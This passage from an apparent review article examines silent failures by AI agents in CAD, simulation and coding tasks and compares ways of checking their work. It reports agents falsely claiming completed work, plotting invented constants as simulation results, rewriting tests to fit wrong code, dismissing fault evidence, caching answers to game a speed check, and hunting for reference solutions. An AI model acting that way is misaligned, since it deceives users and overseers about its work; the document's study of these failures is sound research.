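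The rate also depends on the model. Among valid parts that agents claimed were finished after one script, 37% of DeepSeek's and 31% of Claude Haiku 4.5's were wrong, compared with 10% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 8% of Qwen's. Rodrigues and colleagues had predicted that better models would reduce silent failures much less than crashes, but their results didn't support this. The experiment didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better still.

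Most of the errors were large. Halving all the tolerances changed no verdict, and quadrupling them still left 15 of the 22 silent failures from single scripts.

The first version of the oracle passed some faulty parts. In one plate 8 millimetres thick, Claude Haiku 4.5 had made holes only 5 millimetres deep, and the original checks passed it. When Rodrigues and colleagues added checks of depth and position and regraded 519 attempts, 18 verdicts changed from pass to fail and none changed from fail to pass. The regrading exposed 17 silent failures, so a study with weaker checks would have reported a lower rate of silent failure for the same parts.

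The oracle could also be too strict. One of the three authors, a mechanical engineer who had written neither the tasks nor the oracle, judged 81 of the parts without seeing the oracle's results. Excluding the bracket, the engineer disagreed with the oracle on 3 of the 18 silent failures. Accepting those corrections would lower the silent-failure rate for single scripts only from 14.1% to 12.8%.

### A bracket with two readings

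The bracket accounts for most of the disagreement between the engineer and the oracle. Its description called for a base of 60 by 40 millimetres and an upright wall 8 millimetres thick. The bracket is 40 millimetres deep if the wall stands on the base and 48 if the wall goes behind it. The oracle accepted only 40, while the engineer read the description as putting the wall behind the base. The engineer passed nine of the 13 brackets that the oracle counted as silent failures.

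The description was unclear, although there is a case for blaming the agent. Engineers normally measure the legs of such a bracket from the outer corner, and the description gave the upright leg's "overall height", which suggests that the other dimensions were overall ones too. But a practising engineer read the same words differently. The oracle consistently applied one reading and could not mark a part as correct under the other.

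For the nine brackets that the engineer passed, the main fault is therefore in the request, though the agent is partly to blame because it neither asked which reading the user meant nor said which one it had chosen. The other four were wrong on both readings, so the agent is to blame for those.

Measurements can't resolve this kind of ambiguity. An agent that believes the bracket should be 48 millimetres deep will measure 48 and reasonably call it done. All four silent failures in the checker arrangement involved the bracket, perhaps because the same model filled every role and could misread the description the same way each time. Excluding the bracket, silent failures still fell from 16 to 2 out of 144 when agents had to measure first, so the ambiguity doesn't explain the rule's benefit.

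### Requests that leave choices open

An agent could avoid the problem by asking the user for missing information, but models often don't notice that anything is missing. Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SCICONVBENCH* with 1,142 requests for scientific calculations that lacked information or contradicted themselves. They told each model to look for such problems and ask about them, and a second language model played the user. GPT-5.2 did best on the requests that lacked information, resolving 52.7% of them by asking. In fluid mechanics, no model resolved more than 29.8%. Models were especially likely to miss unstated choices about the solver and the physics, which can determine what problem the simulation solves.

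They were better at contradictions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 82.7% of them through conversation. But models also made *silent repairs*, choosing the right value without mentioning that there was a choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 arrived at the right specification for 31.5% of the contradictory requests about partial differential equations, without fully raising the contradictions with the user in any of those cases. An oracle that checks only the final specification would count these as successes, even though the user can't tell a correct guess from a wrong one.

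Some gaps in instructions give the agent no reason to ask for clarification. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed information from 48 general computing tasks. When they left out a restriction, such as a ban on using certain data, agents completed 77.5% of tasks, about the same as with full instructions, but none of the completed runs respected all the restrictions. It would be harsh to blame the agents, since nobody had told them the rules, but users would still have received finished work that broke those rules.

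Checking the request before writing code can help in CAD. In *Clarify Before You Draw*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find missing or conflicting dimensions and ask about them all in a single message. A second small model then wrote the CadQuery script from the corrected description. On average, the distance between the finished surface and the intended one was 79.9% smaller than with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the share of invalid results fell from 4.8% to 0.9%. Both small models had special training, so asking questions may not explain the whole improvement. Yuan and colleagues also assume that the user can answer every clear question correctly.

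Even an agent that asks good questions can overlook a choice the host application makes for it. In *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to set up a simulation in which water pushes oil through a dome-shaped underground reservoir. The agent asked the user about porosity, viscosity and the wells, and recorded its assumptions. It then wrote three descriptions of the finished model, and three fresh agents each rebuilt the simulation from a different description. All three versions ran and gave plausible results.

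The version that a fresh agent rebuilt from a technical report behaved very differently from the original. Its water quickly sank beneath the oil and spread along the bottom, while in the original the two stayed more mixed. The fresh agent had made the fluids incompressible, but the original used the simulator's default, which was compressible. The first agent had never considered compressibility, so neither its record of assumptions nor the report mentioned it.

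Neither version met the three conditions for a silent failure, because the user had never specified compressibility. But if the user needed one behaviour and received the other, the harm would be the same as from a silent failure. Lie and colleagues suggest that an agent list the settings it leaves at their defaults and either record each one or ask the user to confirm it.

### False claims in customer service and personal apps

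Agents outside CAD also claim to have finished work that they haven't done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from eight model families. In the study, a *false success* is a failed run in which the agent says in its last message that it completed the request. For example, an agent might say it has issued a refund when the database contains none. This isn't always a silent failure in the strict sense, because anyone who checks the account can see that the refund is missing, but a customer who believes the message may not check for weeks.

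| Setting | Failed runs | False successes among failures | False successes among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 of 1,797 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 895 of 4,029 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 442 of 4,050 | 3% | about 0.4% |

In the telecom tasks, unlike the others, the simulated customer could also check the result. That may be why false successes were so rare there, but this was only one setting, with 15 cases, and it differed from the others in other ways too. The rate of false successes also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its reasoning, the Qwen model tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

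Advani found a higher rate in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, shopping and music apps. Agents there record "success" or "fail" in a database, so the count doesn't depend on how they word their messages. In 75.8% of the failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded "success". These runs used GPT-4o and other models from around 2024, and Advani left out two agent designs that never recorded a failure, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents.

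Having a second language model read the conversations did little to help find false successes. Advani tried five models as judges, with several sets of instructions. The best reached an AUROC of 0.64 at telling false successes from real ones, and giving the judges the full task specification didn't improve on this. The judges tended to accept confidently worded claims. They saw only the transcript and couldn't query the database, so the result doesn't show how well a model would judge if it could inspect the outcome.

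A simple statistical classifier trained on word patterns did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on new tasks. If people reviewed the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half the runs it flagged would be false alarms. The classifier also lost much of its accuracy when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

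### Simulations that look right

In engineering and science, a wrong result can look convincing because much of it is right. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes a GPT model that built a simulation of several physical processes in stages. At the third stage, it introduced a wrong value. The check at that stage covered the pattern of the flow, which was correct, but not the size of the numbers. The error carried over into the next two stages and was discovered only thirteen prompts later.

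*Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) reports on agents that built models of factories. Apart from attempts that ran into a limit, every failure was silent. Of the 30 silent errors, 15 were the same mistake in one task. The agents stopped two machines for an operator's break but didn't stop the operator, so the simulator counted the break as working time. It reported that the operator was busy 94% of the time instead of the correct 88%. The harness checked that each model could be built and run, and this check blocked none of the 216 attempts that went through it.

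Silent errors can also outnumber correct answers when agents write the calculation themselves. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce the numerical results of 30 physics papers. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for understanding the method but only 21% for the accuracy of its data. No agent scored above 90% on every measure in any task. These results date from March 2026, and newer models would probably score higher.

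In a task on atomic nuclei, an agent replaced the required equations with a simpler version. The total binding energies and sizes of the nuclei were reasonably accurate, so a quick comparison would have suggested that the script was correct. But the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, and the allowed error was 0.5 million. In another task, the agent correctly described the equations for an atom losing an electron but reversed a condition in the code, which left out the most important cases. Mistakes like these often raised no error.

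One agent's scripts for an electromagnetic simulation finished normally but produced no output. Anyone who opened the output folder could see this failure, but Qiu and colleagues found that agents almost never traced missing or strange output back to its cause.

Some agents invented their output. In a simulation of interacting quantum particles, one agent wrote most of the required method but left out a crucial stage. Its plotting scripts then drew smooth decay curves from constants typed into the code, not from the simulation's results. The files had the right format, but in several figures the values were wrong by orders of magnitude.

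The instructions had forbidden hard-coded results. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents can lose track of early instructions during a long run and fall back on whatever satisfies the required format. Similarly, in the four OpenFOAM runs, the agent replaced the simulation with a formula or its own code. This comes closer to deception than the bushing case does, because the agent presented numbers as simulation results when no simulation had produced them. We can't tell from the output files alone whether the agent meant to mislead anyone. The files also give little sign that the data is invented, though the constants are plainly visible in the plotting scripts.

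## Who checks the result: the agent, a second model or a measurement

A *check* compares an observed value with an expected one. If a user asks for a hole 10 millimetres deep, the agent can read the hole's depth in FreeCAD and compare it with the request. A fault escapes if the check looks in the wrong place, or if the mistake behind the fault also affects the expected value. This second risk depends on how much of the check comes from the agent that did the work. The table starts with the least independent kind of check:

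| Kind of check | What it compares | What the agent still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own review | Its script, or a picture of the result, with its understanding of the request | Everything |
| Tests that the agent writes | The output of its code with answers it worked out itself | The choice of cases and the expected answers |
| Review by a second model | The result with that model's understanding of the request | Any code or explanation it passes on |
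| Measurement by the application | The finished document with a number from the request | Often the choice of what to measure and the number to expect |
| Comparison with a known answer | The result with an answer that somebody obtained beforehand | Nothing |

The order is approximate because an application can measure a part exactly, but a model often decides what the measurement should be, as with the ambiguous L-shaped bracket. The tests that models wrote for themselves in the CADTESTS experiment also belong in the second row, even though software took the measurements. In the GEOS experiment, people wrote the acceptance checks, so the agent supplied neither the measurements nor the criteria for judging them.

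### Why an agent can't vouch for its own work

An agent writes both its script and its tests from its own reading of the request. If it misreads the request, both are wrong in the same way, so the tests pass. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares this to marking one's own homework.

An agent might misread the specification for a program that calculates the stress in a steel bar as it stretches. The bar has a stiffness of 200,000 megapascals and starts to deform permanently at a stress of 250 megapascals. Beyond that point, a hardening parameter of 50,000 megapascals determines how fast the stress rises. The specification defines this parameter as the rise in stress per unit of *permanent* strain, but the agent might read it as the rise per unit of *total* strain.

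At a total strain of 0.002, the stress σ and the permanent strain p must satisfy

σ = 250 + 50,000p

σ = 200,000(0.002 − p)

which gives p = 0.0006 and σ = 280. On the agent's reading, the bar yields at a strain of 250/200,000 = 0.00125, and the stress is 250 + 50,000 × (0.002 − 0.00125) = 287.5. The agent's code returns 287.5. If the agent works out the expected answer by hand, it also gets 287.5, and the test passes.

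A test at a strain of 0.001 would miss the error because the bar hasn't yielded, so both readings give a stress of 200. A test that the stress at a strain of 0.002 lies between 250 and 400, the value for a bar that never yields, would also miss it, because 280 and 287.5 are both in that range.

Tests an agent writes for its own code can still catch places where the code doesn't do what the agent intended, but they are much less likely to catch mistakes in what it intended.

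### What the tests missed in 249 failed runs

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) examined how these weaknesses occur in practice. The study used 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which divides a solid into small elements and calculates how they deform together. Each task specified a calculation in detail and asked for a Python function to perform it. Six models attempted each task five times in each of two harnesses, which let them test and revise their code before submitting it. The researchers then compared the function's output with that of a reference program.

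Of the finished submissions, 249 were wrong, although the agents had done some checking in every case. Hamdi and colleagues sorted the weaknesses in that checking into six kinds, and a run could have several:

| Weakness | Share of the 249 runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests left out relevant cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a 3D program only on a cube, and it failed on a distorted mesh |
| Tests covered only general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 treated a symmetric stiffness matrix as evidence that its formulas were right |
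| Tests and code shared an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 used the same misreading in both |
| The agent adjusted a test to fit its code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| The agent changed the code after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna's last change produced a negative total for permanent strain |
| Tests allowed too much error | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna's tolerance was so large that an answer of zero would have passed |

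The run in the third row closely resembles the steel bar case. Kimi K3 had to write a function that calculates the stress in a material that hardens as it yields. It misinterpreted one of the material's parameters and used that interpretation both in the function and to calculate the expected results for its tests. The tests passed and it submitted the function, which failed four of the five comparisons with the reference program. More tests of the same kind would also have passed. To find the error, the agent would have needed to return to the specification or get expected results from another source.

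The shared errors that the argument predicts appeared in fewer than a third of the failures. Inadequate test coverage was much more common, and an agent could in principle improve that by itself. However, the two largest percentages partly reflect hindsight, because the language models that labelled the runs could see which inputs had exposed each fault. Almost any missed fault looks like a gap in coverage once someone knows where it is. The study also labelled only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often correct code had equally thin tests. Three models agreed on all the labels for 104 runs, and a fourth decided the other 145.

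Other software experiments found gaps that didn't come from a shared misreading. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes an agent that correctly tied certain records to a user but never tested this. When the researchers deliberately tied the records to the login session instead, all the agent's tests still passed, but an independent verifier caught the fault. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents rewrote `make`, a standard tool for building software. Their version passed all their tests but could at first build little more than a simple C program. Trying it on real software exposed missing features that took about another week to fix.

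Having a model review code is not a reliable substitute for testing it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked models whether finished code was correct, and the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The models weren't told who had written the code, so bias towards their own work can't be the whole explanation.

### Agents that explain away the evidence

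A check is useful only if the agent acts on the result. In *Multi-Step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models long programming tasks and found runs in which the agent saw evidence of a fault and dismissed it. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got "not a number" where the documentation required zero. It accepted this because the previous version did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. Claude Fable 5.1 ran a type checker, which looks for mismatched kinds of data. The tool flagged 11 methods, but the agent judged them acceptable. Qwen 3.8 Max reversed two arguments in an email command to satisfy a test it had written, although the official specification was in its folder.

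When agents reported a step complete and mentioned no shortcomings, the step had still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. These reports were therefore weak evidence of success, although they were much more reliable from some models than others. When Claude Opus 5.5 made such a report, the step had failed 26% of the time.

Agents that passed the same steps differed mainly in what they compared their work with. On a task about encrypted connections, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in one run after building an independent test suite from the available files and fixing the faults the tests exposed. In a failed run, Gemini 4 Argon tested its program against only one existing implementation. These two cases illustrate the difference but don't measure its effect.

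### A separate coder and tester

Hamdi and colleagues responded to their findings by dividing the work between two agents. A *coder* writes the function and may run it up to three times before handing a version to a *tester*. The tester gets the task description and a compiled copy of the function that it can run, but not the source code or the coder's conversation. It writes its own tests and sends the coder the names of any failed tests and an explanation of any problems. It keeps its tests for the next version, and only the tester can approve the final submission.

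In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote code to calculate large elastic deformations, and GPT-6 Astra tested it. Fable's first version agreed with a known formula to about eleven decimal places, but the formula covered only a uniform deformation. Astra tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one calculation in response to Astra's comments, which left four failures.

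Astra then moved the whole boundary by the same distance. Every point inside should have moved by that distance too, but one didn't. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative, and the third version passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the final evaluation. Fable's original test had used a known answer, which is the most independent kind of check in the table, but it covered only an easy case.

The pair did best with the roles reversed:

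| Arrangement | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone, able to run code (SimpleAgent) | 96.5% | 77.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone, one response, no code execution | 93.5% | 68.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 alone, one response, no code execution | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| Fable as coder, Astra as tester | 91.8% | 84.7% |
| Astra as coder, Fable as tester | 97.6% | 88.8% |

The rise in Pass^3 from 77.1% to 88.8% may not come from the separate tester, because the models changed too. Opus 5 was the best single agent in SimpleAgent, the harness that Hamdi and colleagues extended to make the pair, but they did not run Fable or Astra alone there. Fable already scored higher than Opus 5 without running any code. Opus 5 gained 11.2 points from SimpleAgent, and the same gain would take Fable alone to 90.6%, slightly above the best pair. That estimate is only a guess, because some models gained nothing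 from SimpleAgent.

Hamdi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and recommend a comparison with single agents given the same computing budget. The best pair's 85 runs cost $65.72, compared with $38.54 for Opus 5. Fable and Astra cost about twice as much per token as Opus 5, which is enough to explain the difference.

### CADSmith's two loops

A second model can also judge a part from measurements and pictures instead of writing tests. *CADSmith* describes a system with two nested correction loops. First, a planner turns the request into a list of components, dimensions and constraints, and a coder writes a CadQuery script.

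If the script crashes, the inner loop gives a model the traceback, relevant documentation and known fixes. The model can try up to three times to correct the code.

The outer loop begins when the script runs. The harness measures the part's volume, bounding box and centre of mass, counts its faces, edges and corners, and renders it from three angles. Claude Opus, acting as judge, compares the measurements and images with the request and the code, then passes the part or describes what is wrong. The other agents use Claude Sonnet, so the judge is a stronger model than the coder. If the part isn't a valid closed solid, the harness rejects it even if the judge passes it.

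After a rejection, another agent revises the script using the judge's comments and a record of earlier attempts. The new script goes through the inner loop again. The outer loop allows five revisions, and from the third onwards the harness prompts the agent to reconsider how it constructs the part.

The test used 100 parts with known correct shapes. Overlap is the volume that the two shapes share, divided by the volume they cover together. Surface error is the average squared distance between their surfaces, in square millimetres:

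| | Scripts that ran | Median overlap | Median surface error | Mean surface error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One script from Sonnet | 95% | 0.81 | 0.55 | 28.37 |
| Both loops, without pictures | 99% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 18.19 |
| Both loops, with pictures | 100% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

Pictures did not change the median surface error but greatly reduced the mean, so they mostly prevented a few very bad parts. On the 25 most complex parts, removing the pictures raised the mean error from 1.42 to 49.68. In the CADTESTS experiment, where the pictures went to the model writing the code and not to a stronger judge, they barely helped.

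The outer loop revised only 12 of the 100 parts, because the judge accepted the other 88 straight away. Most of the rise in median overlap therefore probably came from the planning, the documentation and the crash repair. The experiment didn't include a version with the judge but without the measurements, so it can't show how much the measurements contributed.

The judge also accepted a four-rotor drone frame that had small gaps between its arms and hub. The gaps were hard to see in the pictures, and the measurements looked right. If the gaps completely separated the arms from the hub, counting the solid bodies would have revealed the fault.

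### A stress solver as the checker

A part can match its drawing and still break. In *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback*, Son, Park and colleagues (2026) used a simulation program to test the agent's designs under load. One of their 50 design briefs is for an off-road vehicle frame made from tubes 25.4 millimetres wide. In a crash or rollover, the stress in the tubes must stay below 246.7 megapascals. In certain impacts, the driver's helmet position may move no more than 25 millimetres. The frame must also withstand 1.5 times the rollover load without buckling.

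The agent writes a CadQuery script, exports the design and labels the surfaces where loads and supports apply. The harness divides the design into elements and runs CalculiX, a free stress solver. An ordinary program compares the solver's results with the limits and reports which requirements failed. The agent then revises the design.

Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, attempted all 50 briefs. None of the 400 first attempts met every requirement. One report from the solver raised the share of requirements met by an average of 13.4 percentage points, but only one of the 400 revised designs met them all. With up to ten attempts per brief, GPT-5.5 ultimately met 60.5% of the requirements on average and produced nine fully acceptable designs. It took an average of 68 minutes per brief. Newer models might need fewer attempts.

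The agent also received pictures from the second attempt on and more detailed solver reports after the sixth. Son and colleagues saw a large improvement after each addition. They didn't test repeated attempts without feedback, so the gain combines the effects of the reports and of trying again.

Some repairs solved real engineering problems. When a slender steel column failed in compression and bending, the agent replaced it with four braced members and stayed within the weight limit. In another repair, the agent cut the mass of a spacecraft panel from about 70 to 4.2 kilograms per square metre. The panel looked almost the same afterwards, so a judge that saw only pictures would probably have missed the original fault.

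### The Judge Agent

Many simulations have no known answer to compare against, but a correct result must still obey certain mathematical and physical rules. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that applies such rules automatically. A Plan Agent turns the request into a structured specification. Before any code runs, the Judge Agent checks the units, the starting and boundary conditions, the stability of the method, the type of problem and the amount of computing required. An Execute Agent then writes and runs the simulation. Afterwards, the Judge Agent checks whether the result conserves quantities such as mass, keeps expected symmetries and stays within physical limits.

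Yang reports results on 134 cases:

| Checks in use | Silent failures |
|---|---|
| No Judge | 56 (42%) |
| Checks before the run only | 8 (6%) |
| Checks before and after the run | 2 (1.5%) |

Yang, the paper's only author, founded the company that develops the system and acknowledges this in the paper as a significant conflict of interest. The study's method for deciding which answers were right therefore deserves close attention.

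The strongest evidence comes from 72 of the cases. Twelve outside scientists each submitted six problems they had already solved with their own tools and compared the system's results with their own, so the expected answers came from neither the agents nor the company. A coordinator from outside the company collected the problems before any of them ran, and Yang had defined a correct answer in advance. The expected answers were still approximations, each judged within a tolerance suited to its field.

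The other 62 cases are weaker evidence. Twelve were development problems that Yang used to design the checks, so success on them was expected. The remaining 50 were inputs constructed to make the system fail. The overall failure rate of 1.5% depends on this mixture, so it doesn't estimate how often the system would fail in ordinary work. Even if the 134 cases were a random sample, two failures would be compatible with a true rate of about 5%.

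The system succeeded on 89% of the scientists' 72 problems with the Judge and 53% without it. The Judge could send a problem back for redesign up to three times, so removing it removed extra attempts as well as checks. Yang didn't compare the Judge with an agent that tested its own work or a human analyst applying the same rules.

Both remaining silent failures occurred where the equations have more than one solution. A compressed column, for example, can bow to the left or the right. Either solution can pass the Judge's checks, so the checks don't show which one the real system would follow.

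### Objections to outside checks

Outside checks can reject good work. The checker in the experiment by Rodrigues and colleagues held back 11 correct parts, and the Judge Agent rejected two workable problems because their descriptions were ambiguous. In the stress-solver study, three of the nine designs that eventually succeeded already had mostly sound physics but failed until the agent supplied labels or mass values in the form the checking program expected.

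One remedy is to test the checker on correct results first. Rodrigues and colleagues required a reference solution for every task to pass all of its checks before they tested any agent. But the examples have to be varied. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes a checker written by Qwen3.7 Plus that wrongly treated an omitted optional setting as empty instead of using its default value. Every correct example in the model's own tests included that setting, so the tests never exposed the mistake. Someone other than the checker's author should therefore supply some of the examples, including ones that solve the task in an unexpected way.

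A second model may also miss the same errors as the coder, because models learn from similar material. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that models rate their own output more favourably than people do. Using models from different companies reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. In the finite element study, Fable approved 6 wrong submissions out of 85 as tester, and Astra approved 10. All six of Fable's were on two tasks that single models rarely solved, and both involved the mathematical functions that describe a bending plate.

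Giving the checker different evidence, as well as using a different model, makes its check more independent of the agent. For example, a tester that can't see the source code has to work out the expected result for itself. A measurement or a published solution is better still, because it doesn't depend on another model's reasoning. On tasks that neither model understands, an outside answer of this kind may be the only effective check.

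An agent can also satisfy a check without doing the task. Zeng and colleagues attacked their own checks to find such weaknesses. In one task, the agent had to speed up a cryptography library, and the checking program timed it on repeated inputs. A program that stored its earlier answers appeared to run one function 194 times as fast, while the genuine solution ran it 38 times as fast. The researchers then changed the input slightly on every timed call. Hamdi and colleagues had to isolate one of their harnesses after agents in early runs searched for the reference programs.

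A checker should therefore measure the finished work, not accept values the agent declares, and it should keep some of its test cases hidden. But hiding them makes repair harder. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed, the agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes in one attempt, compared with between a quarter and a half when the message named the failed test. A harness can use one set of tests for feedback and keep another for the final decision.

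Finally, the oracle can be wrong. Zeng and colleagues cite an OpenAI review of SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks. Reviewers flagged 61.1% of the sampled tasks because their tests might reject valid solutions. The first oracle that Rodrigues and colleagues used accepted some invalid parts, so they corrected it and regraded the saved parts. Such faults are a reason to audit the oracle, but they don't justify relying on the agent's own report instead.

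## How reliable the loop is over many steps and attempts

An agent is *capable* of a task if it can succeed at it, *consistent* if it succeeds every time, and *dependable* if its user can tell when it has failed. Pass@k measures capability, Pass^k measures consistency, and claim precision comes closest to measuring dependability. An agent can have one of these qualities without the others. In the finite element experiment, for example, Claude Opus 5 had a Pass@3 of 96.5% but a Pass^3 of 77.1%.

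Suppose one agent makes 60 of 100 brackets correctly and reports the other 40 as unfinished. A second agent makes 90 correctly but reports all 100 as finished. The second succeeds more often, but an engineer has to measure all 100 to find the ten bad ones. The first agent's 60 can go straight to the workshop. If measuring a bracket costs more than making one, the first agent may be the better choice.

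### Thirty scripts in a row

Suppose a scene takes 30 scripts, and each has a 0.98 chance of being right, regardless of whether the others are right. The chance that all 30 are right is 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55.

If the agent notices and repairs 80% of its errors, the chance that an error survives in a given script falls to 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, and the chance that the whole scene is right is 0.996³⁰, or about 0.89. In the other 11% of runs, the agent hasn't noticed the remaining errors, so it will report those scenes as finished too.

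In general, if each of *n* scripts has an error with chance *e*, and the agent notices and repairs a share *d* of its errors, the chance of a correct result is

(1 − e(1 − d))ⁿ

Halving the error rate to 1% therefore has exactly the same effect as raising the share of noticed errors from 80% to 90%. Either change brings the figure to 0.94.

Repair makes more scenes correct, but it hardly changes the chance that a finished scene is correct. Suppose the agent notices the same 80% of errors but stops and reports the first one it notices instead of repairing it. It then finishes 0.984³⁰ of its runs, or about 62%. Since 55% of all runs are correct, about 89% of the finished scenes are correct, almost the same as with repair. To raise that figure, the agent would have to notice more errors or make fewer.

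The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that any error makes the scene wrong. But errors often share a cause, as when a model misreads the units and gets every dimension wrong. In the extreme case, 2% of runs contain 30 wrong scripts and the rest contain none. Each script still has a 0.98 chance of being right, but 98% of the scenes are correct instead of 55%. Some errors are also harmless, such as a slightly different shade of grey. If half of all errors are harmless, the chance of an acceptable scene without repair is 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74.

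Other errors spread to later steps. If an early script makes a table five centimetres too low and later scripts put twenty objects on it, raising the table afterwards leaves the objects sunk into the wood. This counts as one failed scene in the calculation, but the repair is now much larger because all twenty objects have to be moved as well as the table.

### Working parts and failed wholes

The same arithmetic applies to a product with many requirements. *GAMEASG-BENCH* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write 47 complete browser games. The task is general programming, but it allows an unusually clear comparison between meeting individual requirements and meeting them all. Source-level checks search each game's code for required patterns, and behavioural checks play the game in a browser. A game succeeds only if it passes every source-level check and every essential behavioural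 check.

The nine agents passed between 97.7% and 99.6% of the source-level checks, but only between 14.9% and 55.3% of their games succeeded. Four of them show the pattern:

| Agent | Source-level checks passed | Behavioural checks passed | Whole games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 98.0% | 93.2% | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 99.6% | 90.4% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 98.9% | 91.3% | 44.7% |
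| MiniMax-M3 in Claude Code | 98.3% | 70.6% | 14.9% |

The source-level checks make the gap look harder to explain than it is, because code can match a pattern, possibly even in a comment, without working. The behavioural column is the better one to compare with whole games.

An average game had about 7 source-level checks, 2 behavioural checks of basic operation and 11 of core requirements. GPT-6 Astra passed 98.0%, 99.0% and 92.7% of these, respectively. If its failures had been independent, about 37% of its games would have passed every check (0.98⁷ × 0.99² × 0.927¹¹), but 55% did. For MiniMax-M3, the same calculation gives less than 1%, but 15% of its games passed every check. Failures evidently cluster, partly because some games are harder than others and partly because one fault can fail several checks.

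In DeepSeek V4 Flash's driving game, for example, resetting the game or loading a prepared situation stopped its clock, so the car could no longer accelerate or coast and several checks failed together. The agent had tested the game but missed the fault, because its tests either advanced the clock themselves or started from a freshly loaded page. In GPT-6 Astra's restaurant game, almost everything worked, but dragging with a mouse or finger didn't serve the customers.

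Agents that build 3D worlds have the same trouble. *Frontier3DBench* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 current models on 145 tasks, from single objects in Blender to explorable worlds in the game engine Unreal. In the worlds, individual mechanisms averaged 83 points out of 100, but complete activities, in which each action determines what the player can do next, averaged 30. Moving parts averaged only 21 for keeping clear of their surroundings. These are average scores, not success rates.

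The models also scored lower at reproducing a given object or scene than at building one from a description. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged 82 for objects from text and 70 for objects from several pictures. The two kinds of task have different scoring formulas, so the gap doesn't measure difficulty alone. A gap still makes sense, because a reproduction has to match the particular chair in the photographs, while many chairs would fit a written description.

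### Harder parts and more retries

*Text2CAD-Bench* measures how success changes with difficulty, on 600 CAD designs in CadQuery. Level 1 covers basic solids, level 2 combines several of them, and level 3 needs advanced operations such as sweeping an outline along a curve. Level 4 consists of practical designs, such as consumer products and medical devices. A result is invalid if the script crashes, runs for more than 60 seconds or produces no usable solid. Overlap compares the valid parts with the correct shape, where 1 is a perfect match:

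| Model | Invalid, levels 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | Overlap, levels 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11% / 20% / 68% / 61% | 0.59 / 0.50 / 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% / 44% / 70% / 54% | 0.54 / 0.48 / 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% / 13% / 13% / 17% | 0.44 / 0.35 / 0.20 |
| Text2CAD, a specialised model | 11% / 6% / 2% / not tested | 0.08 / 0.04 / 0.04 |

Longer scripts alone don't explain the drop at level 3, so the advanced operations themselves must be harder. The reference solutions make about 11 calls to CadQuery at level 1 and 27 at level 3. If GPT-5.2's chance of failure per call had stayed the same, about 25% of its level 3 results would have been invalid, but 68% were.

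The last row shows that counting only crashes can miss failures. By level 3, the specialised model almost always produced a valid solid, but rarely the correct one.

These figures include up to three retries with the error message. *Text2CAD-Bench* gives no results for a single attempt, so it can't show how much the retries helped. Gao and colleagues measured this for Blender, using 212 kinds of object. They gave 11 models up to two retries after a crash, each with the failed script and the traceback. The share of scripts that ran rose from 69.2% to 97.2%, which means retries produced a working script in about nine in ten of the cases that first crashed. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 55% to 94%, and Claude Opus 4.7 from 91% to 100%. They didn't compare these retries with fresh attempts, so some of the gain may come simply from trying again.

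The models then worked freely in full coding harnesses, where they could run Blender and edit their scripts for 10 to 15 minutes. Almost every script now ran, but for objects that a model had built both with and without the harness, the shapes were no closer to the reference. Both results fit the arithmetic of the 30 scripts. An agent can hardly miss a crash, but a script that builds a crab with a detached leg can run without an error message.

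### Training a model on the loop

Developers can also use the loop to improve the model itself. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, a program gives each attempt a score called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Niu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intent to Execution*, did this for CadQuery with the reward

R = E × (aG + bJ)

where E is 1 if the script runs and 0 if it crashes, G is the overlap with the correct shape, J is a score from GPT-4o, and *a* and *b* are weights. Multiplying by E prevents a broken script from earning anything. It also means that an excellent script with one misspelt command earns no more than nonsense.

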